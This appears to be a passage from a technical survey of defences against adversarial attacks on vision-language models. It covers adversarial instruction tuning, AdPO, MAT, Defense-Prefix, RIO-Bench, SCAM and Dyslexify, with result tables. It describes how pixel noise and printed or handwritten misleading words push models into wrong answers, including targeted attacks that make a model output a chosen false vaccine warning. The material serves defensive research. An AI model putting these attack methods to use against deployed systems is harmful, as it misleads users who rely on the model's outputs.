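When size and resolution are equal, the encoder pretrained on attacked images still beats FARE4 by more than 28 CIDEr points under attack. The training data differ, but a larger network alone does not explain ΔCLIP's advantage over FARE4.

AdvXL-H is an encoder trained on attacked web data and then on attacked ImageNet photographs. AdvXLCLIP-H skips the ImageNet stage. On clean TextVQA images, LLaVA scored 42.3% with AdvXLCLIP-H and 21.0% with AdvXL-H. Its captions for attacked COCO images scored 57.2 with AdvXLCLIP-H and 43.9 with AdvXL-H. The extra training on ImageNet labels therefore seems to have halved LLaVA's score on questions about text in images and made it less robust to attacks.

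Malik and colleagues conclude that training on attacked images with captions is what makes an encoder robust in a VLM, and that scale alone is not enough. Their evidence that scale is not enough is weaker, because their example of training without captions, a ViT-B/16, is also a much smaller network and was trained on far less data. A proper test would need a large encoder trained on a similar number of attacked images without captions.

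Malik and colleagues tried to keep CLIP's accuracy on clean images by using it alongside AdvXL-G, a robust encoder and larger relative of AdvXL-H. Adding CLIP raised the COCO score on clean images from 110.4 to 125.9, but lowered the score under attacks at 4/255 from 93.2 to 18.1, because the attacker only needs to mislead the weaker encoder.

Attacks made for one encoder had little effect on encoders from a different family but could carry over to related ones. Noise computed against a LLaVA with FARE4, a fine-tuned CLIP, lowered the COCO score of a LLaVA with plain CLIP from 126.5 to 88.8 at 4/255 and to 44.9 at 8/255. A LLaVA with AdvXL-H scored 107.5 on the 4/255 images, compared with 108.4 on clean ones. All three models used the same language model, which suggests most of the damage happens in the encoder.

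### Checking an encoder before using it

Training a LLaVA for every candidate encoder is expensive, so Malik and colleagues first check whether a candidate's vectors carry meaning in much the same way as CLIP's. They freeze both encoders and train only a matrix W that converts the candidate's vector φ_r(x) into CLIP's space. The loss, averaged over the images in a batch, is

$$L_{\text{align}}(W) = 1 - \cos\left(\phi_c(x),\; W\phi_r(x)\right)$$

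where φ_c(x) is CLIP's vector for the same image. The candidate can then classify images using CLIP's text vectors for the labels, just as CLIP does. Malik and colleagues attack the images with ten PGD steps at 1/255 and measure how often the classification is still right. The check takes six epochs of training for a single layer and doesn't need a language model.

AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well on the check, while four encoders trained only on attacked ImageNet photographs did worse. One of the four, the ViT-B/16, performed worst of the robust encoders in LLaVA, so the check correctly predicted its failure.

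It is less clear whether the check could rank two similar encoders, because the ones tested in LLaVA differed so much. The check may also miss abilities that classification doesn't require. AdvXL-H passed, but LLaVA answered only 21.0% of the clean TextVQA questions correctly with it. A defender who needs the model to read documents should test reading separately.

### Training against wrong next words

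Adversarial instruction tuning applies the min-max objective to the VLM's whole answer. For an image x, a question p and a correct answer y made up of T tokens, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta\left(y_t \mid y_{<t},\; x+\delta,\; p\right)\right]$$

Here y_{<t} is the part of the correct answer before token t. The inner search looks for noise that makes the correct tokens improbable.

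Suppose the right answer to "What animal is this?" is three tokens, "A", "dog" and a full stop. On the clean photograph the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, so the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.38. If the noise lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.02 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss rises to 4.07. The noise depends on the question as well as the image. If the question were "How many steps are there?", the noise would be chosen to lower the probability of the right number.

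The search uses standard PGD, but each gradient must pass back through the language model and the projection before it reaches the encoder and the pixels. With three PGD steps, each weight update takes four passes through the whole VLM instead of one.

Wang and colleagues applied this training to ΔLLaVA. To reduce the computing resources needed, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the language model's weights. They trained Δ²LLaVA4 with three PGD steps at 4/255 and Δ²LLaVA8 with five steps at 8/255. Training Δ²LLaVA8 took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 graphics processors. VQAv2, in the table below, is a set of general questions about photographs.

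| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE4 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA4 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA8 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

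The largest gain is on VQAv2 at 8/255, where training at 8/255 raised accuracy from 41.1% to 52.4%. But this training also lowered other scores. Δ²LLaVA8's clean COCO score is 11.5 points below ΔLLaVA's, and it also does worse than ΔLLaVA on COCO at 4/255. On Flickr30k, another captioning dataset, its clean score fell from 80.0 to 66.0, while its score at 8/255 rose only from 44.6 to 45.0. Δ²LLaVA4 looks like the better choice unless the defender mainly expects strong attacks on question answering.

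Training at the larger budget did help against targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the model produce a particular sentence, such as a false warning about vaccines. Wang and colleagues ran 5,000 optimisation steps on ten images for each of six target sentences. At 16/255, the attack produced the target sentence in 65.0% of attempts against FARE4, 26.7% against TeCoA4, 20.0% against Δ²LLaVA4 and 3.3% (two of 60) against Δ²LLaVA8.

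A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is ignoring its images. At 4/255 none of these defended models produced a target sentence, but the quality of their captions for the attacked images varied widely. The average CIDEr score was 65.2 with TeCoA4, 80.4 with FARE4 and 113.3 for Δ²LLaVA4.

The number of attack steps may matter too. Malik and colleagues' targeted attacks on FARE4 ran for 10,000 steps and largely succeeded at 8/255, while Wang and colleagues' shorter attacks nearly always failed at that budget. The two groups also used different target sentences and versions of FARE4, so the number of steps may not be the only reason for the difference.

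### Why the encoder has to be robust first

Malik and colleagues used much the same objective, with three PGD steps at 4/255, but froze the encoder and trained only the projection and the language model on attacked images. When they started from AdvXLCLIP-L, this training raised the average captioning score under APGD-Ensemble from 41.6 to 43.5, and question answering from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, captioning fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and question answering from 51.9% to 49.4%.

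The gain in question answering is probably real, since it appears on all four datasets. The gain in captioning is small for a test on 500 images per dataset. Under a single APGD attack at 4/255, neither average changed by more than half a point, so the extra training helps little if the defender expects only weak attacks.

Δ²LLaVA4, which was trained with the same budget and number of steps, gained 3.4 points on COCO and 2.8 on VQAv2 at 8/255. The two studies therefore roughly agree that, at 4/255, adversarial instruction tuning adds a few points to a VLM that gets most of its robustness from its encoder.

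The same training made a LLaVA with plain CLIP worse on both clean and attacked images. On clean images, its average captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its average question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. Its scores under APGD-Ensemble were close to zero. Even under the weaker single attack at 4/255, the budget used in training, its captioning score fell from 9.6 to 3.3.

A likely reason is that the language model gets almost no usable information to learn from. Noise at 4/255 moves plain CLIP's vectors so far that a dog photo's vector may resemble that of a quite different image, and the language model still has to learn to answer "dog". It can lower its loss by relying less on the image and guessing from the question and the usual wording of answers, which would also make it worse on clean images.

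A frozen encoder may not be the whole problem, though. Wang and colleagues' method lets the encoder change during this stage, but when they tried adversarial instruction tuning with plain CLIP, they got what they call a "completely crashed model".

These defences often make models report objects that aren't there, but good robust encoders also seem to limit this side effect. POPE tests for it with questions about whether a given object is in the picture. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the F1 score (which penalises both missed objects and false reports) was 86.4 with CLIP, 77.1 with FARE4 and 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L. Adversarial instruction tuning raised the last figure to 84.8. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the score slightly, from 84.8 for ΔLLaVA to 84.2 and 83.0 for the two tuned versions.

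### How many steps, and at which stage

Malik and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps while training from AdvXLCLIP-L.

| PGD steps in training | Captioning, attacked | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| 1 | 42.1 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 43.5 | 30.2 |
| 5 | 42.7 | 29.8 |

One step gives about a third of the possible gain in question answering. Five steps take 50% more computation than three and score slightly lower. The drop may be chance, but these results give no sign that a longer search would help at this budget.

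LLaVA's first training stage adjusts only the projection. Adding attacked images to this stage as well changed the scores under attack to 42.0 for captioning and 30.7% for question answering. Malik and colleagues reasonably conclude that this isn't worth the computation.

### Whether to update the encoder

The two studies differ on how to handle the encoder during adversarial instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues update it slowly, at 1/20 of the base learning rate. Malik and colleagues found that updating it lowered the captioning score under APGD-Ensemble from 43.5 to 35.1, below the 41.6 they got without any adversarial instruction tuning.

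Part of the disagreement is only apparent. Wang and colleagues compared Δ²LLaVA with ΔLLaVA, which had no adversarial tuning. The improvement they found shows that the training as a whole helped, but updating the encoder may have contributed nothing. Training with ΔCLIP frozen might have worked even better.

Training with an updated encoder improved COCO captioning under strong attack in one study and damaged captioning in the other. The most likely cause of this difference is the learning rate. Malik and colleagues say they used LLaVA's default hyperparameters, and if their encoder learned at the same rate as the rest of the model, it changed much faster than ΔCLIP did.

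The encoders also differ. ΔCLIP is larger and was pretrained with noise of up to 8/255, so it may have been able to lose more robustness and still resist attacks.

Malik and colleagues argue that pretraining on attacked images gives the encoder robust features that later training can destroy. This fits their results for AdvXL-H, which lost robustness in its extra ImageNet stage. Two more runs would settle most of the question: AdvXLCLIP-L with a learning rate reduced to 1/20, and ΔCLIP with no updates. Until then, freezing the encoder is the safer default because it is the only option that either group compared directly with its alternative.

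### AdPO: training the encoder through a small VLM

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) combines elements of both routes. It computes the loss from the answers of a small, complete VLM but adjusts only the vision encoder, which is then moved to a larger model. The small VLM joins CLIP's encoder to a language model with 450 million parameters, so training takes far less compute than it would with LLaVA's 7 billion.

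The method adapts preference optimisation, a technique that developers use to make language models favour answers people like. Ordinarily the training data contain a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. AdPO has the model write both. Its description of the clean image is the preferred answer, y_w, and its description of the attacked image x′ is the rejected one, y_l. The first loss, with the question left out of the notation, is

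$$L_{\text{PIO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x')}\right)$$

where π_θ is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the sigmoid function and β is 0.1. At the beginning the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good description and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.63.

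This loss doesn't reward the model for describing the attacked image correctly. It only makes one particular wrong description less likely. AdPO therefore adds a second loss:

$$L_{\text{AIO}} = -\sum_{t}\mathrm{sg}(p_t)\log p_t$$

Here p_t is the probability that the model, given the attacked image, assigns to the t-th token of the good description, and sg means that training treats this factor as a fixed weight. A token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.35 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 contributes only 0.05. Under the usual loss, the second token would contribute 4.6 and dominate the update. Liu and colleagues expect the weighting to reduce overfitting, because tokens that the model rates as very unlikely have less influence on training.

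AdPO uses FARE's search to generate the noise and needs no labels or human captions. It trains on ImageNet for two epochs with ten PGD steps at 2/255. The table compares its results in LLaVA with those of a FARE encoder trained at the same budget.

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
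| FARE | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 35.5 | 17.6 |

AdPO loses very little performance on clean images and is substantially more robust than FARE. This is strong evidence that the training loss matters even when the encoder, the images and the search for noise stay the same. Liu and colleagues also found that putting more weight on the second loss improved performance under attack and hardly affected clean performance, so the two losses seem to serve separate purposes, as intended.

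When Malik and colleagues tested AdPO under APGD-Ensemble, it still beat FARE4 but performed well below their own models. They attribute the gap to a limit on what fine-tuning can achieve while the encoder has to stay compatible with an existing VLM. AdPO is nevertheless promising for a defender who can't pretrain an encoder or obtain one like AdvXLCLIP-L.

### MAT: attacks on the text as well

In some applications, the attacker can change text as well as images. A seller might alter both a product's photograph and its description to rise in search results. In *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024) train models against both kinds of attack at once, a method they call multimodal adversarial training (MAT).

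Searching for the worst combination of words and noise would be very slow, so MAT chooses them one at a time. It first replaces one word of the caption with a plausible alternative that makes the caption match the image less well. Then it uses two PGD steps at 2/255 to make the image match the altered caption even less. It then trains all the model's parameters to match the altered image and caption. Each training step took 8.8 seconds for CLIP, compared with 461 seconds when the search for a replacement word used the full training loss over the batch instead of a single image and caption.

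Waseda and colleagues tested CLIP on Flickr30k with an attack that changes the image and one word. Under this attack, CLIP trained with MAT ranked a correct caption first for 36.4% of images, compared with 27.5% for a version of TeCoA adapted to retrieval and 27.1% for FARE. Ordinary fine-tuning scored only 0.6% under attack but was the most accurate on clean data, at 92.1% compared with MAT's 84.6%.

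Each training image in these experiments had one caption, although many others would also have been correct. Waseda and colleagues therefore added more captions or images to the pairs and trained again. The table shows how this changed the 36.4% for CLIP and the corresponding 47.1% for ALBEF, another model that matches images with text.

| Added to the training pairs | CLIP, points | ALBEF, points |
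|---|---|---|
| Captions by other people | +9.2 | +5.8 |
| Captions by an image-captioning model | +3.9 | +1.7 |
| Simple word edits of the caption | +2.7 | −2.5 |
| Image edits guided by the caption | +2.9 | +8.1 |
| New images generated from the caption | +1.5 | +4.9 |
| Random distortions of the image | −0.8 | +1.2 |

They argue that an added image-text pair helps when its image and text agree, it differs enough from the original pair, and it still resembles the original data. For the dog photograph, the caption "A brown dog rests on some steps" meets all three conditions. A random edit that turns "dog" into "steps" makes the caption no longer match the image, and swapping one word for a synonym adds almost nothing new. An image model that draws a new dog from the caption may produce a picture unlike the photographs in the dataset. On COCO, adding such images lowered ALBEF's figure by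 5.9 points.

Human captions gave the most consistent gains, but this may be partly because they came from the same datasets as the test captions and so closely resembled them. Image edits worked best for ALBEF on Flickr30k, so varying the text may not always be better than varying the images. However, using more than two edited versions per image could reduce robustness.

For a VLM that generates text, the added captions matter more than the attacks on words. The BLIP captioning model takes only an image as input, and under attack it scored 77.8 CIDEr points with FARE and 74.4 with MAT. Adding the human captions to MAT raised BLIP's score to 83.6.

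### Defences that need no retraining

A defender without the computing power for adversarial training can instead alter the input while the model is in use. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image before giving it to a LLaVA model with a standard CLIP encoder. Performance under attack rose from near zero to levels comparable with robust models, and performance on clean images changed little.

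Adding random noise works because the attack's optimised noise is much more fragile than the content of the photograph. The vectors of attacked images had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to those of the clean originals. Random noise raised this to 0.71, partly undoing the attack before the language model received the vectors. In the model with adversarial instruction tuning, the similarity was already about 0.95, and random noise made almost no difference.

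How far to rely on such a defence depends on what the attacker knows, and the tests differed a good deal in this respect.

| Defence | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|
| Δ²LLaVA | Computed with full access to the model; untargeted at up to 8/255 and targeted at up to 16/255 |
| Malik and colleagues' tuned LLaVA | Computed with full access; untargeted and targeted at up to 8/255 |
| AdPO | Computed with full access; untargeted at up to 4/255 and targeted at 4/255 |
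| MAT | Image noise at 2/255 together with one changed word |
| Random noise | Computed with full access to the model but without the noise the user would add; also computed over many noisy copies |

Malik and colleagues test random noise in a setting they call "black-box", although their attacker has access to the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and lacks only the processing applied at the time of use. A stronger attacker in their tests knows that the defender adds noise, and averages the loss over many noisy copies of the image to find a change that survives the noise. The defence still helped considerably against this attacker, but they state that the result doesn't extend to one with full knowledge who adapts to the defence. Random noise is therefore useful as a temporary measure for an undefended model, but it doesn't replace a robust encoder.

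Changing the question has less effect. Malik and colleagues told the model that the image might be, or certainly was, adversarial, and also tried putting random characters or sentences before the question. Earlier work had reported improvements from such changes under a single APGD attack. Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, these changes only marginally improved the undefended LLaVA's captions. They helped more in models with robust encoders, whose vectors still contained enough of the original image for a better prompt to help.

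## Training against misleading words in images

Training images for typographic attacks are easy to make, since a program only has to print a wrong word on each photograph. It is harder to decide what the model should learn from them, because people often want a model to read the text in an image.

### Why a word can outweigh an object

In CLIP's web training data, a caption that mentions a dog may accompany a photograph of a dog, a book cover with the word "dog" on it, or a picture with both. The training loss treats all three as matching pairs and does not distinguish the animal from the written word.

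Suppose CLIP's vectors had only four components: how much an image looks like a dog, how much it looks like a cat, and how clearly it shows the written words "dog" and "cat". The label "dog" might have the vector (0.7, 0, 0.7, 0) and the label "cat" (0, 0.7, 0, 0.7). A photograph of a dog with a large card reading "CAT" might have (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). Its similarity is about 0.42 to "dog" and 0.56 to "cat", so CLIP labels the photograph "cat" although nothing in it looks like a cat.

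Real image vectors contain information about written words, though not in a neatly separate part. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed wrong class names on photographs and trained linear classifiers to recover the names from the vectors inside CLIP-type encoders. At the last layer, these classifiers identified the printed word more than 99% of the time. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

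An encoder's training data affect how easily written words mislead it. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested encoders on photographs of objects beside handwritten sticky notes. A ViT-B/16 encoder trained on CommonPool, a large web collection, matched the photograph to the object rather than the written word in 88.7% of cases. The figure was 71.2% when the training data included only the CommonPool images and captions that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches. CLIP probably gives high ratings to images whose captions repeat the text in them, so filtering with CLIP would pass its susceptibility to written words on to the new encoder.

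It is less clear whether an encoder responds to the meaning of the word or mainly to the visual texture of its letters, a question Wang and Ma (2025) study in *Textural or Textual*. Their dataset contains pairs of words that share a meaning but look different, as "sofa" and "couch" do, and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. If appearance dominates, a model trained to disregard "sofa" may still be misled by "couch".

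### Printing the training images

In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) made their training images with the method from PAINT, a defence from Ilharco and colleagues (2022). They started from ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes.

1. Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 224 pixels, and crop the central 224 × 224 pixels.
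2. Pick one of the 99 wrong class names.
3. Pick a font (Roman, Courier or Times), a size from 20 to 40 points, and one of eight colours: red, green, blue, cyan, magenta, yellow, white or black.
4. Give the letters a one-point outline in a different colour, which keeps them legible on most backgrounds.
5. Print the word at a random position where all of it is visible.

Despite the random choices, every image shows crisp, level, printed letters floating over the scene. None has a card with a shadow, or handwriting.

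### Three early ways to use them

PAINT fine-tunes CLIP's vision encoder on the printed images and then mixes the new weights with the original ones:

$$\theta_{\text{PAINT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

For comparison, Azuma and Matsui ran PAINT, which mixes CLIP's original and fine-tuned weights, with α = 0.35. A weight that fine-tuning moved from 1.0 to 2.0 therefore ends at 1.35. Mixing preserves more of CLIP's general ability but reduces its protection against misleading words.

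Materzyńska and colleagues, also in 2022, left the encoders unchanged and multiplied their output vectors by a learned matrix. This projection separates what an image shows from the words written in it. In the four-component example, an ideal projection would delete the last two components, and the dog with the card would become (0.6, 0). They learned the matrix from ImageNet and 182,329 English words.

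Defense-Prefix learns one new token, which the defender inserts before each class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". In the example, the token would move the vector for the label "cat" from (0, 0.7, 0, 0.7) towards (0, 1, 0, 0), so the word on the card would no longer raise the score for "cat". The method doesn't change the encoders or the image vectors, so the image vector would still contain the word.

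The loss for each photograph x and its printed version x̄ is

$$L = -\log p_{\text{DP}}(y \mid \bar{x}) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{DP}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here y is the right class, p is the set of class probabilities with ordinary labels, and p_DP is the same set with the token inserted. The first term is low when CLIP correctly classifies the image with a misleading word printed on it. The second term measures how much the token changes CLIP's predictions on the clean photograph. Azuma and Matsui gave the second term a weight λ of 3. Without this term, average accuracy on clean images was 55.4% instead of 60.9%.

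The table compares the three methods on ViT-B/32. It gives average accuracy in per cent on ten ordinary datasets, the same ten with words printed on the images, and three sets of photographs of objects with physical labels attached.

| Method | Clean images | Printed words | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Materzyńska and colleagues' projection | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
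| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

PAINT performs best of the three on printed words but worst on real labels. It adjusts a whole encoder to the printed images, so it may have fitted their fonts and outlines too closely. Defense-Prefix adjusts only one vector to the same kind of images, so it is less able to overfit to those details.

Defense-Prefix's lead over the projection on real labels comes largely from averaging three sets equally, although they contain 171, 110 and 1,000 photographs. Across all 1,281 photographs, Defense-Prefix classified 773 correctly and the projection 770. Defense-Prefix is still preferable because the projection lowers accuracy on clean images by 12 points.

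The token also works in other models that use CLIP's text encoder. Azuma and Matsui put it into RegionCLIP, an object detector, without further training. When the detector was given the objects' positions, its detection score on COCO images with printed words rose from 25.0 to 41.0, compared with about 65.5 on clean images. LLaVA cannot use the token because it takes only the vision encoder from CLIP.

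### One mug, two questions

Suppose a photo shows a mug with a label reading "phone". A model should answer "a mug" when asked what the object is and "phone" when asked what the label says. Because the image is the same in both cases, the model has to use the question to tell whether the word matters. The three early methods targeted the first question, and a model can do well on that question by losing the ability to read.

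Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, built RIO-Bench to test whether models can ignore text when asked about an object and read it when asked about text, using the same photographs for both. They started from TextVQA, whose photographs also have object labels from another dataset. Each photograph has one question about an object and one about text, and each question appears with and without a misleading word added to the photograph. The test set has 3,166 photographs.

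For a question about an object, the added word names an object that isn't in the image, which may be closely related to the right answer or quite different. For a question about text, a language model writes a short phrase that contradicts the right answer, such as "Go" where a sign reads "Stop". The program prints the phrase away from the sign, because placing it right beside the sign could make the question ambiguous even for a person. None of the added text gives the vision-language model instructions, which would be a separate problem.

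Undefended models did poorly on object questions when misleading words were added to the images. Qwen2.5-VL answered 96.9% of multiple-choice object questions correctly on clean images, 71.5% when the added word was distantly related to the right answer, and 58.0% when it was closely related. Its accuracy on text questions fell less, from 84.6% to 78.1%.

Waseda and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 16,000 images in two ways. In ignore-text training, every example is an object question with a misleading word in the picture. In read-or-ignore training, half the examples are object questions and half are text questions, all with misleading words. Both methods use prepared images and LoRA. Read-or-ignore training took two and a half hours on one H100 graphics processor for the smaller LLaVA-1.5.

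The table gives the results for three of the six models. The open-ended score rises when the model's answer matches an object in the picture and falls when the answer is close to the added word.

| Model and training | Objects, multiple choice, attacked | Objects, open-ended, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.3 | 42.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| – ignore-text | 97.6 | 51.7 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
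| – read-or-ignore | 97.0 | 50.9 | 53.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4 | 29.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| – ignore-text | 98.7 | 54.0 | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| – read-or-ignore | 98.7 | 52.8 | 84.1 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 59.2 | 13.0 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| – ignore-text | 98.8 | 54.5 | 58.5 | 44.4 |
| – read-or-ignore | 98.6 | 53.2 | 81.3 | 81.7 |

After training to ignore text, LLaVA lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on questions about text in clean images. Replacing half the object questions in the training set with text questions restored the ability to read text and kept almost all the protection. Llama became much better at text questions on clean images than before any training. Part of that gain may come from practice with similar questions, since the training photographs and questions also come from TextVQA.

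The near-perfect multiple-choice scores probably overstate the protection. The added word is always one of the wrong options, so a model can read it and rule it out. After ignore-text training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.4% on clean images but 99.7% when the picture contained a closely related wrong word. Attacked images should not be easier than clean ones unless the added word helps the model find the answer. Open-ended questions have no options to eliminate, so their scores are better evidence. Those scores also rose, from 29.4 to 52.8 for Qwen3-VL with read-or-ignore training.

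RIO-Bench also leaves out the second question about the mug. The answer to a text question is always in the original photograph, never in the added word. A model could therefore do well by following a simpler rule, such as ignoring any text that looks pasted on, and would then fail when a user asks what a pasted label says. A defender could guard against both shortcuts by also training on questions that ask for the added word and on images in which the added word names the object correctly.

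The training carries over to other datasets but can reduce accuracy on clean images. On Typo-D, a separate set of typographic attacks with two answer options, read-or-ignore training raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 73.9% to 98.0%. The model's average score on four sets of diagrams, charts, documents and infographics hardly changed, going from 85.1% to 84.7%, while ignore-text training lowered it to 77.6%. The smaller LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 62.2% to 91.7% on attacked Typo-D images but fell from 94.9% to 86.3% on clean ones.

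### The language model learns to choose

Waseda and colleagues also tried read-or-ignore training on one part of the model at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the questions about objects were multiple-choice.

| Part trained | LLaVA-1.5-7B: objects, attacked | LLaVA-1.5-7B: text, clean | Qwen2.5-VL: objects, attacked | Qwen2.5-VL: text, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 49.5 | 65.9 | 84.6 |
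| Vision encoder | 83.8 | 41.7 | 62.3 | 84.6 |
| Language model | 97.8 | 50.5 | 98.5 | 83.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 53.3 | 98.5 | 84.3 |

Training the language model alone gives nearly the full benefit. Training the vision encoder alone protects LLaVA somewhat but makes it worse at reading, and doesn't help Qwen2.5-VL.

Unlike pixel noise, which required a robust encoder first, a printed word leaves the evidence for the object largely in place. LLaVA's encoder also processes the image without the question, so its output can't depend on whether the user is asking about the word or the object. The language model receives both the encoder's output and the question.

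Another solution is to tell the encoder what the user wants. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image. In one test, ImageNet photographs had a sticker in the middle naming a different class. An instruction to ignore the text made the encoder more robust, and other instructions could make it represent the text instead. This would work well for the mug if something in the system turned each question into the right instruction.

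### Handwritten labels and larger language models

The images in SCAM, a dataset introduced by Westerhoff and colleagues, are closer to what an attacker would produce in practice. Nine people photographed objects at home, in shops and on the street, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The 1,162 photographs contain 660 kinds of object and 206 different words. Each photograph has a clean version, in which a patch of the note's colour hides the word, and a synthetic version, with the word printed back onto the note.

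In each test, the model chooses between the object and the written word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and printed ones by 36. The accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP at 336 pixels fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, so it chose the word about two thirds of the time. Larger notes lowered accuracy more.

The LLaVA models in the next table all use that encoder, yet they do better than the encoder alone. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

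| Model | Clean | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

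Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can compensate for a vulnerable encoder. Results for the largest LLaVA and Gemma models support this, but the middle-sized ones are no better than the smallest, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama does worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. Size seems to help but isn't enough on its own, and the quality of the language model's training may matter as much. Larger language models also did better on tests of reading text in images, so a model can resist misleading words without becoming worse at reading.

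Westerhoff and colleagues tried two simpler remedies, and neither worked. They trained a LLaVA model with an encoder that loses only 25 points on SCAM instead of 65, but the model was not clearly more robust and performed worse overall. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made hardly any difference.

Their comparison of handwritten and printed words is useful to anyone who generates training images with a program. The two versions of a photograph gave the same outcome about 85% of the time for the CLIP-type models and about 81% for the larger VLMs. This is good evidence that printed words can stand in for handwritten ones when testing an undefended model, but weaker evidence about a model trained on printed words, which may have learned to recognise the printing. PAINT's results show why a defence also needs a test on real labels.

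### Defences that need no training

Dyslexify, a method from Hufe and colleagues, removes the attention heads in CLIP's vision encoder that pass on written words. Attention heads are components that determine which areas of the image the encoder draws information from.

1. Print text in a known place on 10,000 photographs. Score each head by the share of its attention to the image that falls on the text.
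2. Switch off the highest-scoring head. Keep it off if accuracy on images with misleading words improves.
3. Go on to the next head. Stop when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

The search switched off at most 10.1% of the attention heads. Like training, it needs images with words printed on them, but it uses them only to choose the heads and computes no gradients.

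Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify with Defense-Prefix on ViT-L. On the 1,000 real labels that Azuma and Matsui had photographed, accuracy was 54.4% with no defence, 62.2% with Defense-Prefix and 71.0% with Dyslexify. On a set of 180 photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, Defense-Prefix did much better than Dyslexify, with 82.8% accuracy against 60.6%. The larger set has more varied objects and words, so it probably deserves more weight. On three sets of ordinary images, Dyslexify was between 0.2 and 1.7 points less accurate than the undefended encoder.

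Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model that detects melanoma in photographs of skin, and found that misleading words lowered its accuracy by up to 22%. Dyslexify raised accuracy under attack by up to 19.3%. Losing the ability to read matters little for a model like this, because it doesn't need to read to detect melanoma.

Dyslexify is less likely to help a model like LLaVA, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge. It stops certain attention heads from writing to the single summary vector that CLIP compares with captions, but LLaVA uses the vectors for separate areas of the image, which still contain the word. Hufe and colleagues also argue that they couldn't test an adaptive attack because printed text can't be optimised by gradients, but such a test could instead try many words, fonts and positions and keep whichever works.

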